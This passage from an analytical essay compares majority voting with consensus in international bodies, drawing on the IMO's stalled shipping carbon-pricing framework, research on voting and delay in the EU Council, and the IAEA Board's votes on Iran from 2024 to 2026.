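It is hard to say how many votes the threats changed. Governments had approved the same framework six months earlier, and a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN shipping agency talks end without carbon price deal*, attributes the delay to pressure from the United States. But some governments had their own doubts. MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026) quotes the head of the International Chamber of Shipping, the main association of shipowners, as saying in May that many states still could not adopt the rules without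 further changes.

The October vote is one of the few in this history in which a majority power openly affected the outcome, and members used it to postpone a decision. Under a strict consensus rule, the framework's supporters could have blocked the postponement, but they still could not have adopted the framework over Saudi and American objections.

### The search for consensus in 2026

The committee returned to the subject at its regular session from 27 April to 1 May 2026, where nearly 100 delegations spoke. According to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026), the session ended with a commitment to rebuild consensus, and Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez told members that they also had to rebuild trust. The committee set up a working group and allowed governments to propose new changes to the draft it had approved a year earlier. Schuler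 reports that delegates chose to move on rather than force a vote.

Both sides said most countries agreed with them. Il Nautilus' *Shipping* (2026) reports that the Clean Shipping Coalition, a group of environmental organisations, said most members supported the framework. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Delays Decisions but Maps Steps for Net-Zero Framework* (2026) quotes Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, as saying that a "minority bloc" had previously overwhelmed a "silent majority", which was now speaking up. The same article puts the number of states supporting the framework at 55 to 59, depending on who was counting.

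Fifty-nine votes in favour would not have been enough if the opponents had turned up in similar numbers, because 30 votes against would then defeat an amendment that needs two-thirds. Schuler describes the group that wanted to reopen the talks as about as large as the one that supported the framework.

Support seemed to grow over the summer. The working group met from 1 to 4 September, and observers thought at least two-thirds of states now favoured a central system for charging ships and collecting the money. Other delegations firmly rejected Japan's suggestion that shipowners direct their own contributions instead. A Chinese proposal that included rewards for cleaner ships was more popular. But the meeting did not produce a final text, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). The two-thirds estimate is weaker evidence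 than a vote, because it came from observers of a closed meeting and concerned a general approach, which a government could support while still voting against a particular charge.

A second meeting, from 23 to 27 November, also failed to settle the differences. Several delegations argued that Annex VI of MARPOL, the part the framework would amend, could not contain mandatory contributions. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026) lists this among the new obstacles. If those delegations were right, even a two-thirds majority could not lawfully adopt the charge by amending Annex VI, and a government that lost the vote would have a legal reason to reject the result.

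### December 2026: no vote and a weaker text

The committee's next session opened in London on 30 November. Members had reserved Friday 4 December to resume the special session and decide on adoption, but on the opening day the committee extended its ordinary meeting to include that Friday. IMO had circulated the framework for adoption at the special session, so by not resuming it, members ruled out a vote that week without having to defeat the proposal.

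Dominguez preferred this course. He said reaching consensus mattered more than rushing to adopt measures without bringing all sides together, according to the Greek newspaper *Oikonomikos Tachydromos*. Cyprus Mail reports that he wanted to avoid another divisive vote because much regulatory work would remain afterwards.

The chair of the greenhouse gas talks drew up an outline that lay between the framework and the weaker alternatives, and the committee approved it at the closing meeting as a basis for further negotiation. The outline would replace the two targets with a single one that later splits into two, but it leaves open when the split would happen and how strict any of the targets would be. It also includes an idea from a group of countries, among them Saudi Arabia and Iraq, to let shipowners invest in emissions-cutting projects instead of paying into the fund. A delegate told Carbon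 Brief that if shipowners chose the projects and kept the profits, small island states would be the last to benefit.

The text therefore moved towards the opponents' position on both the targets and the money. It may not have moved far enough to satisfy the United States, which rejects any global carbon levy and has proposed a voluntary reward scheme that would also cover liquefied natural gas. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, notes that the framework is technically still under consideration, but thinks governments are increasingly unlikely to adopt it in its original form.

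### How much time a vote could have saved

If governments change the substance of the text, IMO must circulate it for another six months before they can adopt it. The next talks are due in April 2027. If governments agree on a text then, they could adopt it in October at the earliest. After adoption, the rules take 16 months to enter into force.

| Date of adoption | Earliest entry into force |
|---|---|
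| October 2025, as planned | February 2027 |
| December 2026, with no changes of substance | April 2028 |
| October 2027, after agreement in April | February 2029 |

A successful vote in October 2025 would therefore have brought the rules into force about two years before the earliest date now possible. A successful vote in December 2026 would have saved about ten months. In the ozone negotiations of 1990, a vote would have saved two days at most. A delay can last much longer when, as in the shipping talks, consensus fails and the text has to go through the notice period again.

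But a vote would have saved time only if it had reached two-thirds, and a failed vote might have made the framework harder to revive. The committee also could not have used its majority power to shorten the 16 months, because the treaty requires at least ten months for objections and six months after that, even if every party supports the change.

### Whether a minority blocked the majority

Environmental groups blame a few countries. World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) argues that most countries backed the core design and that a handful thwarted it. Supporters can add that MARPOL allows a two-thirds majority to decide so that a few governments cannot stop the rest, and that any government can opt out of the result. On this view, members gave the opponents a veto that is not in the treaty.

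In October 2025, more governments voted for delay than against it. Some of them may have acted out of fear, which would be a good reason to criticise the United States, but it would not show that a two-thirds majority was ready to adopt the framework. Suppose two-thirds of the governments that voted for delay had then voted against adoption, and the other third had joined the opponents of delay in voting for it. If the governments that abstained in October had abstained again, the framework would have narrowly failed, though their support could have saved it.

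The supporters' claim is more plausible for the autumn of 2026, when observers thought the supporters had reached two-thirds. They may have avoided a vote because some of the governments backing them preferred consensus or would have changed sides under renewed American pressure. Carbon Brief was not sure that even the weaker text would win enough votes.

### Why the right to opt out did not calm the opponents

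At ICAO, the right to file a difference makes losing a vote less serious. But opting out under MARPOL would have done little for the framework's main opponents, because most of what they feared did not depend on their own ships.

DiBella objected that American consumers would end up paying a carbon tax on goods that cross international waters. Most of those goods travel on ships registered in other countries. If the United States had opted out, it could have exempted American ships, but foreign shipowners would still have paid the charge and could have passed it on to American customers. Saudi Arabia was worried about its oil sales, which would fall if ships around the world bought less oil, whether or not it applied the rules itself. Neither government could protect itself by opting out, so both had reason to stop other countries from going ahead.

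An outvoted state can threaten to ignore a decision or leave the body, both of which happen after the vote. The United States also tried to influence the vote itself by threatening to punish countries that supported the fee, which gave them a reason not to vote for it. A majority power offers little protection against such threats, because the rule for counting votes does not stop one government from punishing another for its vote.

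Another change to Annex VI went much more smoothly. At the May 2026 session, in the middle of the dispute over the framework, the committee adopted an emission control area for the North-East Atlantic. It covers waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coasts of Britain, France, Spain, Portugal, Ireland, Iceland, Greenland and the Faroes. Ships in the area will have to burn fuel with no more than 0.10 per cent sulphur, and stricter limits will apply to nitrogen oxides. IMO reported no dispute about the area in its account of the session, and says it will enter into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months after the meeting. The limits will apply a year later.

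Fuel for the new area is also expensive. On 30 November 2026, Ship & Bunker listed marine gas oil, which normally meets the sulphur limit, at $1,079 in Rotterdam and ordinary low-sulphur fuel oil at $687. That 57 per cent difference is larger than the one between fuel oil and the biofuel blend in Singapore. But a ship needs the more expensive fuel only while it is in those waters. The neighbouring countries get most of the benefit, through cleaner air and less lung disease, and their own trade bears much of the cost. No money goes into an international fund, and the rule does not threaten the sale of oil as a whole. An American or Saudi government could dislike the area and still have little reason to put diplomatic effort into blocking it.

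The contrast suggests that opposition depends less on how much a rule costs than on who pays and whether they can avoid paying. But this is only one comparison, and the two measures differ in many other ways. For example, earlier control areas provided a legal model for the new one, while nobody had ever put a global price on emissions.

### Whether the rules could have worked without the opponents

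IMO cannot enforce its own conventions. Each government applies them to ships that fly its flag and sets the penalties, and governments have limited powers to inspect foreign ships in their ports. The framework would have needed more cooperation than most rules, because someone would have had to check each ship's fuel, record what it owed and collect the money. Cyprus Mail lists the work left for governments after adoption, including guidelines, certificates, inspections and managing the funds.

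Opponents had some grounds for arguing that a rule without broad agreement would be hard to carry out. The State Department said that Liberia, Panama, Saudi Arabia and Argentina had backed its effort to consider alternatives, and that some of its partners represented a significant share of the world's tonnage. If a large registry opted out, shipowners elsewhere could move their ships to it, which would reduce the fund's income and take business from governments that had stayed in. If the objectors' fleets reached half of the world's tonnage, the objectors could block the amendment.

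But an opt-out would not necessarily free a ship from the charge. The European Union, China and Brazil support the framework, and ships registered in Panama still call at Rotterdam and Shanghai. Inspectors there could ask for proof of payment, though this might provoke the kind of retaliation the United States had already threatened. Many shipping companies also want a global rule. Before the December session, 107 industry organisations asked governments to agree on one, and the industry has warned that it will otherwise face a patchwork of national and regional charges. The framework could probably have worked on many routes without the United States, but it would have been much more fragile without Liberia and Panama as well.

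Waiting for consensus does not guarantee that the opponents will cooperate either. They gained a year's delay in 2025 and a softer text in 2026, so they have some reason to keep refusing. In a statement attached to the December outline, Tonga warned that the outline only postponed the main arguments until the next session, when they might prove impossible to settle. Tuvalu's transport minister, Simon Kofe, said his country would consider pursuing the matter elsewhere, including at the International Court of Justice.

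## The Council of the European Union: how often it votes and how much time majority rule saves

A government that dislikes a new IMO shipping rule can opt out of it, but a government that loses a vote on a European Union (EU) law normally has to apply the law, and the EU's Court of Justice can rule against it if it refuses. Losing a vote therefore has more serious consequences in the EU than at the IMO. Even so, ministers in the Council of the European Union, where the 27 member states decide on laws, outvote some of their colleagues every year, often enough for researchers to measure whether majority rule speeds up decisions.

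Ministers cannot pass most laws alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes them, and the directly elected European Parliament usually has to agree. Diplomats based in Brussels, called permanent representatives, settle most of the text before the ministers meet.

### The qualified majority

About 80 per cent of EU legislation passes by qualified majority, according to the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*. A qualified majority requires votes in favour from at least 55 per cent of the member states (15 of the 27), representing at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If the proposal does not come from the Commission or the EU's foreign policy chief, the required share of states rises to 72 per cent, or 20 states.

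States can block a proposal on the population test only if at least four of them oppose it. Von Ondarza and Stürzer (2024), in *The State of Consensus in the EU*, put Germany's share of the population at 18.7 per cent, France's at 15.1 and the Czech Republic's at 2.4. If those three opposed a law, the other 24 states would have only 63.8 per cent of the population, but the law would still pass. The law would fail if Estonia, with just 0.3 per cent of the population, joined them.

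According to the Council of the European Union's *Voting system*, an abstention counts as a vote against under qualified majority voting but does not prevent a decision under unanimity, which governments have kept for subjects they consider sensitive.

Even a minority too small to block a proposal can delay it. According to EU Monitor's *Council decides by qualified majority vote*, opponents who have at least 55 per cent of what they would need to block a proposal can ask for a postponement while ministers look for a solution. On the population test, that is a little over 19 per cent of the EU's population, so Germany and Ireland together would be enough.

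### How often ministers vote against a law

Von Ondarza and Stürzer, of a German research institute, collected more than 1,300 public votes held between the Lisbon Treaty, the EU's last major reform, and September 2023. No government voted against in almost 83 per cent of them, and every government voted in favour in 64 per cent. That means that in nearly a fifth of the votes, at least one government abstained and none voted against. An abstention has the same effect on the count as a vote against, so the choice between them affects only the public record.

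The latest figures suggest that agreement is becoming less common. EUmatrix, a firm that sells monitoring of EU politics, analysed over 1,700 decisions up to March 2025 in *EU Council consensus now below pre-Brexit levels*. It found that more than 70 per cent of decisions were unanimous between 2020 and 2022, but that the share had since dropped below 60 per cent. Its update, *EU Council* (2026), extends the data to the end of 2025 and shows the same trend, with Hungary as the main outlier. These figures treat an abstention as dissent, so they should be compared with the 64 per cent, not the 83 per cent.

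Older estimates are higher. LSE's *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union* (2013) estimated that 75 to 85 per cent of legislative decisions each year had no negative votes or abstentions. Part of the gap may be because researchers counted different decisions, so the fall since then is probably smaller than it looks.

The rate of agreement also varies by subject. Von Ondarza and Stürzer compared the share of votes in which no member state voted against before Britain left the EU in 2020 with the share afterwards.

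| Subject | Before Brexit | After Brexit |
|---|---|---|
| Finance | 85% | 93% |
| Institutional questions | 67% | 100% |
| Justice and home affairs, including asylum | 80% | 70% |
| Environment | 70% | 58% |

Britain's departure explains some of the rise in the first two rows. Britain was on the losing side 167 times, or in 16 per cent of the public votes held while it was a member, and it lost most often on institutional questions. France lost five times in the whole period. Germany and France were first outvoted together in March 2024, on a law about people who work through online platforms.

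The losing side usually has one to three members. Four or more governments rarely lose a vote together, even when the others have enough votes to pass the measure without them. Von Ondarza and Stürzer found no case in which all four members of the Visegrád Group (Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia) lost together. They infer that when all four object, the negotiations continue.

These records have large gaps. Bochtler, Majewski and colleagues explain in *Documentation European Union Council Monitor* that governments must publish their votes on legislation but not most of their other votes. The data leave out votes on sanctions and on the position that ministers take into talks with the Parliament. They also cover only the final text, after most of the bargaining is over, and omit proposals that ministers drop for lack of support.

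### Why ministers avoid contested votes

Dorothee Heisenberg, a political scientist, attributes the pattern to habits of compromise. She found that between 1994 and 2001 governments used majority voting in only 19 per cent of the cases where they could have. Golub and Ovádek (2024), in *Informal procedures, institutional change, and EU decision-making*, cite her among the scholars who think that governments keep negotiating after they have enough votes, so that no government is isolated. The same ministers and diplomats meet year after year, and a government that is generous today can expect the same treatment when it is in trouble. *Taming of the shrews* describes a similar norm among the EU's heads of government, who sometimes unite against a colleague who breaks it.

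After holding 45 interviews with Council participants between 2006 and 2008, Stéphanie Novak came to a different conclusion in *The Opacity of Consensus* (2011). In Novak's account, the government holding the presidency chairs the negotiations and wants to pass as many laws as it can before its six-month turn ends, so it usually stops negotiating once it has a qualified majority. The remaining opponents then have to decide whether to register a vote against a law that will pass anyway, and most of them don't.

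Ministers avoid voting no mainly to escape blame, according to Novak (2014) in *Decisions made by consensus in the Council of the European Union*. Journalists and voters at home tend to treat a no vote as a failed negotiation, and the minister may later have to get the same law through the national parliament. Diplomats also worry that a reputation for opposition will weaken them in the next negotiation. Ministers do sometimes vote no to impress a lobby or the voters, but Novak found this mostly in Denmark, Germany and Britain.

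She also explains why there is seldom a show of hands. The presidency announces that it has a majority, and the text passes if nobody objects. Everyone in the room has been privately working out whether the opponents can block it. A government that revealed its position early would lose bargaining power, because the presidency would stop offering it concessions if sure of its support and would look for votes elsewhere if sure of its opposition. The presidency also benefits from the vagueness, since a formal count might reveal that its majority was very narrow.

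Novak and Heisenberg disagree about what happens to the losers. Heisenberg thinks the others change the text until the losers can accept it, while Novak thinks the losers often get little and keep quiet. Hoyland and Hansen (2010) studied 44 controversial directives, which are EU laws that each country implements through its own legislation, and found only a very weak relationship between what a government wanted and how it voted. Governments supported new laws even when they preferred the existing ones. That fits Novak's account better, although some of those governments may have received concessions on other laws, which the study would not show.

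The voting rule can also produce agreement more directly. Häge (2013) argues that a diplomat with an unpopular position looks for others with similar views until they have enough votes to block the proposal, and the presidency then has to satisfy them. If most governments join such a group at some stage, the final text will take account of nearly everyone's views, even if no government values compromise for its own sake.

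Kleine (2013) argues in *Informal Governance in the European Union* that the majority holds back partly to keep governments from defying EU law. A law sometimes imposes a sudden cost on one group in one country, and that group may press its government hard enough to make it disobey. If governments began to ignore laws, every member would have less reason to trust the system. The others therefore make an exception for a government in serious trouble at home, not necessarily asking for anything in return.

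Her example is apple wine. In 2007 the Commission proposed to define wine as a product made from grapes, which would have forced producers of *Ebbelwoi*, a kind of cider from the German state of Hesse, to rename their drink. This happened during an election campaign in Hesse. The parties competed to denounce Brussels, and a few people suggested that the state should leave the EU. Ministers could have adopted the definition by majority. Instead, they sent it to an informal committee of government officials, which gave the Germans what they wanted.

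The case shows that ministers will accommodate a government that has a local problem, but domestic pressure may not have been the only reason. Novak's interviewees described an unwritten rule against outvoting a large state, and Germany is the largest. Apple wine is also an odd example because it comes from agriculture, where Kleine herself finds the most voting. In the years with available figures, ministers adopted roughly a third of farm laws over explicit dissent. In the early 1980s they set farm prices over Britain's objections.

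Novak agrees that ministers usually try to accommodate a colleague who claims a vital national interest. She regards such cases as exceptions, while Kleine thinks the whole system depends on them. Novak's account probably explains more about ordinary laws, because it also explains why governments that received no special treatment abstain or stay silent. Kleine's is more useful for the few cases in which a majority has the votes but still gives way.

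### The asylum vote of September 2015

Ministers did not give way over the relocation of asylum seekers in September 2015. Hundreds of thousands of people had crossed the Mediterranean that year, and Greece and Italy could not cope with the number of asylum claims. On 9 September the Commission proposed moving 120,000 asylum seekers to other member states, with a quota for each. The EU treaties allow ministers to adopt such temporary measures by qualified majority when a sudden inflow causes an emergency.

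They voted on 22 September, thirteen days after the proposal. The Czech Republic, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia voted against, and Finland abstained. The opponents met the four-state minimum for blocking but had only about a tenth of the EU's population. Poland voted in favour, so the vote does not contradict the finding that the Visegrád Group has never been outvoted as a bloc.

Carrying out the decision was much slower. Together with an earlier scheme for 40,000 people, which ministers had agreed without outvoting anyone, it set a target of relocating 160,000 people over two years. Governments relocated about 35,000. Hungary took nobody and the Czech Republic took twelve people. Poland's new government, which took office that autumn, refused to take part in a scheme its predecessor had supported. The schemes also fell short because they covered only nationalities whose asylum claims usually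 succeeded, and fewer people qualified than the Commission had expected.

Slovakia and Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the decision. The Court dismissed their case in September 2017, the month the scheme ended. In April 2020 it ruled that Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic had broken EU law by failing to meet their obligations under the scheme, but by then it was too late to relocate anyone under it.

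The vote had other drawbacks. Hungary still considers it a violation of its sovereignty, according to von Ondarza and Stürzer, and cites asylum policy when it argues for a return to unanimity. When ministers later adopted a position on a wider asylum reform by majority, Hungary and Poland tried to move the subject to the European Council, where heads of government decide by consensus, but the other member states refused. The two countries then blocked the leaders' joint conclusions on migration for several months, and the European Council's president issued some of them in his own name.

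The emergency procedure produced a binding law in under two weeks. Under unanimity, any of the four opponents could have blocked it. It is harder to say how many of the 35,000 people were relocated because of the vote, because governments that supported the quotas might have accepted some of them voluntarily.

### Did the power to vote matter when nobody voted?

To find out whether majority rule saves time, researchers first have to establish when it applied in practice. According to the usual history of the EU, it existed only on paper for about twenty years.

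In 1965 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, withdrew his senior representatives from the Council. The immediate dispute was over farm finances and the powers of the Parliament, but de Gaulle also objected to moving more decisions to majority voting, which was due to happen in January 1966. The boycott ended that month with a text known as the Luxembourg Compromise. All six members promised that when very important interests were at stake, they would look for solutions everyone could accept. France added that the discussion must then continue until they were unanimous. The other five did not agree, and the text records the disagreement.

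Many historians say that this gave every government a veto and paralysed the Council until the Single European Act, a treaty reform, took effect in 1987. Kleine doubts that the compromise changed much, because ministers had hardly been voting before it. In the first eight years they adopted between four and ten decisions against a minority, out of more than five hundred. The number rose well before the reform. A former legal adviser to the Council counted about ten votes in 1980, forty in 1984 and almost eighty in 1986. Ministers took 15 per cent of their decisions by vote in 1987 but 9 per cent two years later, although the reform had given them more opportunities to vote.

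Golub and Ovádek are sceptical about such counts, partly because the contemporary sources contradict one another. The Commission called majority voting "standard practice" in 1977, while the legal adviser remembered only a few isolated votes a year from that time. More importantly, Golub and Ovádek argue that the number of votes is the wrong thing to measure, because the threat of a vote can work even when no vote is held. One can instead measure whether proposals subject to majority rule moved faster than those that needed unanimity.

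Some governments still try to preserve the old veto. *Not dead yet* describes a commitment by several member states to support one another whenever one of them claims a vital interest. This can protect a government that would otherwise be outvoted, but only if the group has enough votes to block a decision under the voting rule.

### How long EU laws take under each rule

The standard method is to measure the time between the Commission's proposal and its adoption by ministers, then compare the delay under different rules. In an early version of their work, König and Schulz (1997) found that majority rule shortened the delay and that giving the Parliament a role lengthened it. These two factors had by far the largest effects of any they tested. Regulations, which apply directly in every country, passed faster than directives, and laws on the EU's core economic business passed faster than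 other laws.

Studies that leave out undecided proposals can understate how much time majority voting saves. Suppose that ten proposals need a majority and each takes a year. Another ten need unanimity; five of them take a year, and the other five are still undecided after four years. A researcher who counts only the finished proposals will find an average of one year under both rules and conclude that majority voting saves nothing. Schulz and König (2000) criticised an earlier study for leaving out undecided proposals. The earlier study also did not allow for differences between policy areas, and its data stopped in 1986, so it provided little evidence about the Parliament.

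Event history analysis avoids the problem. It estimates the chance that a proposal still waiting at a given moment will pass soon afterwards, so a proposal that has been stuck for four years counts as evidence of delay. Golub, in *In the Shadow of the Vote*, applied it to directives that the Commission proposed between 1974 and 1995. He found that majority rule did speed up decisions, but also that the Council of the 1970s was "anything but paralyzed", so historians had exaggerated the effect of the Luxembourg Compromise.

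König (2007) used a larger dataset, covering all the Commission's proposals from 1984 to 1999, and added information on what each member state wanted. This information helps to separate the effect of the voting rule from the effect of agreement among governments, since some proposals pass quickly under any rule because governments agree on them. Majority rule still made decisions easier, but the process as a whole slowed significantly over those years, even though the treaties extended majority voting to more subjects.

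The researchers agree that majority rule saves time but disagree about much else. König and Schulz thought in 1997 that treaty reform had sped up decisions substantially, whereas Golub thought its importance had been overstated. Both could be partly right. If majority rule already worked in the 1970s wherever the treaty provided for it, a reform would speed up decisions only on the subjects it moved from unanimity to majority. It is also unclear how much the Parliament slows decisions. The Parliament was one of the two strongest influences in the 1997 results, but König found ten years later that it lengthened the process only modestly.

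In the most recent test, Golub and Ovádek examined whether decisions became faster after the Paris summit of December 1974, where the heads of government informally promised to stop making every decision depend on unanimous consent. If an informal veto had been holding up legislation, decisions should have become faster afterwards, but they found no significant change. They argue that the formal rules had been working as written both before and after the summit, so there was no veto to remove. They also note that the boycott of 1965 reduced the number of new laws while it lasted but not in later years.

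A null result can also arise because governments ignored the promise and kept the veto. Golub and Ovádek reject this explanation mainly because Golub had found in two earlier studies that the formal voting rule affected proposals throughout the 1960s and 1970s. Those studies covered only directives.

All this research has trouble separating the effect of the voting rule from the effect of the subject, because governments required unanimity on the subjects where they most feared being outvoted. A tax law that takes five years might take nearly as long under majority rule, because taxes are contentious. Comparing laws within the same policy area only reduces the problem, since governments can treat two proposals on the same subject very differently.

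The date of the Commission's proposal is also an imperfect starting point for measuring delay. Kleine finds that the Commission makes most of its proposals because national leaders have asked for them, so some of the bargaining happens before the measured period begins. If the Commission waits to propose a law that needs unanimity until it expects every government to agree, the measured delay will be too short, and the benefit of majority rule will look smaller than it is.

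### Evidence from a laboratory and from other organisations

An experiment can deal with the first problem, because the experimenter decides who gets which rule. Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg ran one in *Decision Costs in Legislative Bargaining* (2013). They had small groups divide a sum of money. One member proposed a division and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, the sum shrank and they tried again. Some groups needed a majority to pass a proposal and others needed unanimity. The groups that needed unanimity rejected more proposals and lost more money through delay.

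This experiment provides the clearest evidence that unanimity itself causes delay. But its participants had no voters to answer to, could not refuse to carry out the result, and had nothing to discuss except money. A majority could also leave someone with nothing and move on, which ministers who will meet again next month would hesitate to do.

In *Decision-making in International Organizations* (2022), Thomas Sommerer, Theresa Squatrito, Jonas Tallberg and Magnus Lundgren compared 30 organisations between 1980 and 2011, measuring how much the number of decisions each one adopted grew from year to year. The number grew faster in organisations with more majority rule in their charters. The finding is useful because it covers bodies much weaker than the EU. But it concerns only the number of decisions, and a body can adopt many minor resolutions every year while an important one waits. States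 that trust one another may also be more willing to write majority rule into a charter, and they would probably agree more often under any rule.

### Emergencies and organisations without courts

Almost all of the EU evidence comes from ordinary legislation, which governments negotiate over months or years. There is no good reason to expect majority rule to save the same amount of time when a decision has to be made within a week. It might save more, because governments have no time to persuade the last opponent. It might save less, because a shared danger can bring governments together without a vote. EUmatrix found its highest rates of unanimity during the Covid-19 pandemic and the first year of the war in Ukraine, when member states agreed quickly on joint spending and looser rules for state aid. But Britain had just left the EU, which would have raised the rate anyway.

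The public voting records largely omit the decisions that most resemble those made in a security crisis, such as sanctions, which require unanimity. Von Ondarza and Stürzer add that majority rule does not guarantee speed even on ordinary subjects, because talks can stall for a long time when governments split into several large groups, none with a majority.

A vote also settles more in the EU than in most other organisations, because the law binds outvoted countries and a court can enforce it. A minister who expects to lose therefore has a reason to compromise early. Where an outvoted state can ignore the result or opt out, as at the IMO, the threat of a vote is weaker, and bargaining may take just as long as it would without one. Even with a court, enforcement can still be slow. The Council adopted the asylum decision in thirteen days, but a ruling against the governments that refused to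 apply it came four and a half years later.

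## The IAEA and the chemical weapons organisation: votes taken in a crisis

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that its 193 members have given up chemical weapons. Neither is backed by a court like the EU's, where the Commission can sue a government that refuses to apply a law it voted against. Governments in both organisations usually look for consensus, but they have voted repeatedly when accusing a member of breaking the rules, because the accused state and its allies seldom accept the accusation.

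Under the IAEA's statute, the 35 members of its Board of Governors have one vote each and decide most questions by a simple majority of those present and voting. OPCW members should decide by consensus where possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority, according to the news site Syria Direct. Neither body counts abstentions. When OPCW members voted on Syria in 2021, 87 of the 136 states taking part, or 64 per cent, supported the motion. That was less than two-thirds, but the motion passed because 34 states abstained and only 15 voted against.

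### The IAEA's votes on Iran

Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA obliges it to declare its nuclear material and let inspectors check it. Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places Iran never declared, and Iran had not credibly explained them. Between June 2020 and November 2024, the Board adopted five resolutions urging Iran to cooperate. *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*, a page from the United States Institute of Peace, gives the vote count for the June 2024 resolution.

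In a report dated 31 May 2025, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three locations. Twelve days later, the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted the resolution, and China, Russia and Burkina Faso voted against it, according to AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025).

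| Date | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Board did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | Called on Iran to explain the uranium traces |
| 12 June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance |
| 20 November 2025 | 19 | 3 | 12 | Demanded access and information about Iran's uranium stockpile |
| 10 June 2026 | 21 | 3 | 10 | Repeated its demands and said it was ready to go further |
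| 9 September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | Reported Iran to the UN Security Council |

The IAEA's statute requires its Board to report a finding of non-compliance to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions. But in its June 2025 resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the Board said only that it would deal with the timing and content of that report later.

By November 2025 Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and inspectors could no longer check the stockpile. That month, in a resolution of the same title, the IAEA's Board told Iran to provide precise information and access "without delay". It also asked Grossi to report before each quarterly meeting on the uranium's location, quantity and enrichment level. Drawing on a report by Grossi, the Board noted that inspectors had not verified the most enriched uranium for more than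 five months. The bombing began on 13 June, and five months from then is 13 November, so the report was probably no more than a week or so old when the Board voted.

The next resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of United Nations* (2026), came a year after the finding. The Board regretted that Iran had done nothing to remedy its non-compliance, but still did not report Iran to the UN Security Council. Grossi issued another report on 1 September 2026, and eight days later the Board voted to refer the matter to the Council, over the opposition of Russia, China and Niger (Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026)).

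The Board thus acted on one report in 12 days and on another in eight, but took almost fifteen months to get from the finding to the referral. In 2005 and 2006 the same two steps took about five months, according to *IAEA Referral to UNSC Revives a Two-Decade Dispute as War Complicates Diplomacy* by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. In the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), the four sponsors say the Board put off its report at five meetings in a row to give Iran time to change course.

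The Board could report Iran without the Iranian government's cooperation, but it needed that cooperation to get inspectors back in. The sponsors' explanation therefore makes sense, because they were holding back the report in the hope of regaining access for inspectors. They may also have lacked the votes at first, since a government willing to find Iran in breach might not have supported a referral the same day. Support grew from 19 votes to 23, but this does not show that any government changed its mind, because some seats on the Board change hands every year.

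The referral imposed no new sanctions, as bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026) points out. Only the Security Council could do that, and Russia and China, which had just lost the vote in Vienna, have a veto there. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict research organisation, called the resolution "an exercise in futility" in AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026). After the referral of February 2006, by contrast, the Council demanded in July that Iran suspend enrichment and imposed sanctions that December. Those sanctions, suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal, had already come back into force in September 2025, so the new referral could add even less.

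### Iran's response to the votes and to the strikes

Iran's cooperation with the IAEA collapsed in June 2025, but Israel began bombing Iran the day after the Board's vote, so the timing alone does not show whether the vote or the bombing caused the collapse.

On 12 June, before the bombing started, Iran responded to the vote by announcing that it would expand enrichment, according to Asia Business Daily's *IAEA Adopts Resolution on Iran's Failure to Fulfill Nuclear Inspection Obligations*. Chronicle India's *IAEA Finds Iran in Non-Compliance with Nuclear Obligations* (2025) reports that Iran planned to build a new enrichment plant at a secure, undisclosed site and replace older centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Both steps would have made the inspectors' work harder, but neither closed an existing site to them.

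Iran suspended cooperation only in late June, under a new law. It cited safety and the IAEA's failure to condemn the Israeli and American attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). The IAEA (2025) reported that the suspension would last until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided certain conditions had been met. Iran later let inspectors occasionally visit some undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power station, but kept them out of the bombed ones. This pattern fits a reaction to the strikes better than one to the vote, which did not single out the bombed sites.

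The earlier censures also suggest that the strikes were the main cause. After five resolutions against Iran, the IAEA could still estimate just before the bombing that the country had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, a short technical step from weapons grade. Since the bombing, it has been unable to say what happened to that material.

The vote could still have done harm indirectly if it encouraged the attack. *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, from Al-Manar, a Lebanese broadcaster sympathetic to Iran, claims that Israel and the United States used IAEA warnings to justify their strikes. But UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025) mentions that rumours of an imminent Israeli attack were already circulating on the day of the vote, and a campaign of that size could not have been prepared overnight.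 At most, the vote may have affected the timing or given Israel a better argument for attacking.

The vote of November 2025 is a better test of how Iran reacts to being outvoted, because it came five months after the first war and three months before the next. After the vote, Iran formally cancelled its agreement with the IAEA on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*. This was a real loss, but perhaps not a large one, because Iran had given the inspectors no information about its stockpile since the strikes, and the return of UN sanctions in September had already given it another reason to abandon the agreement.

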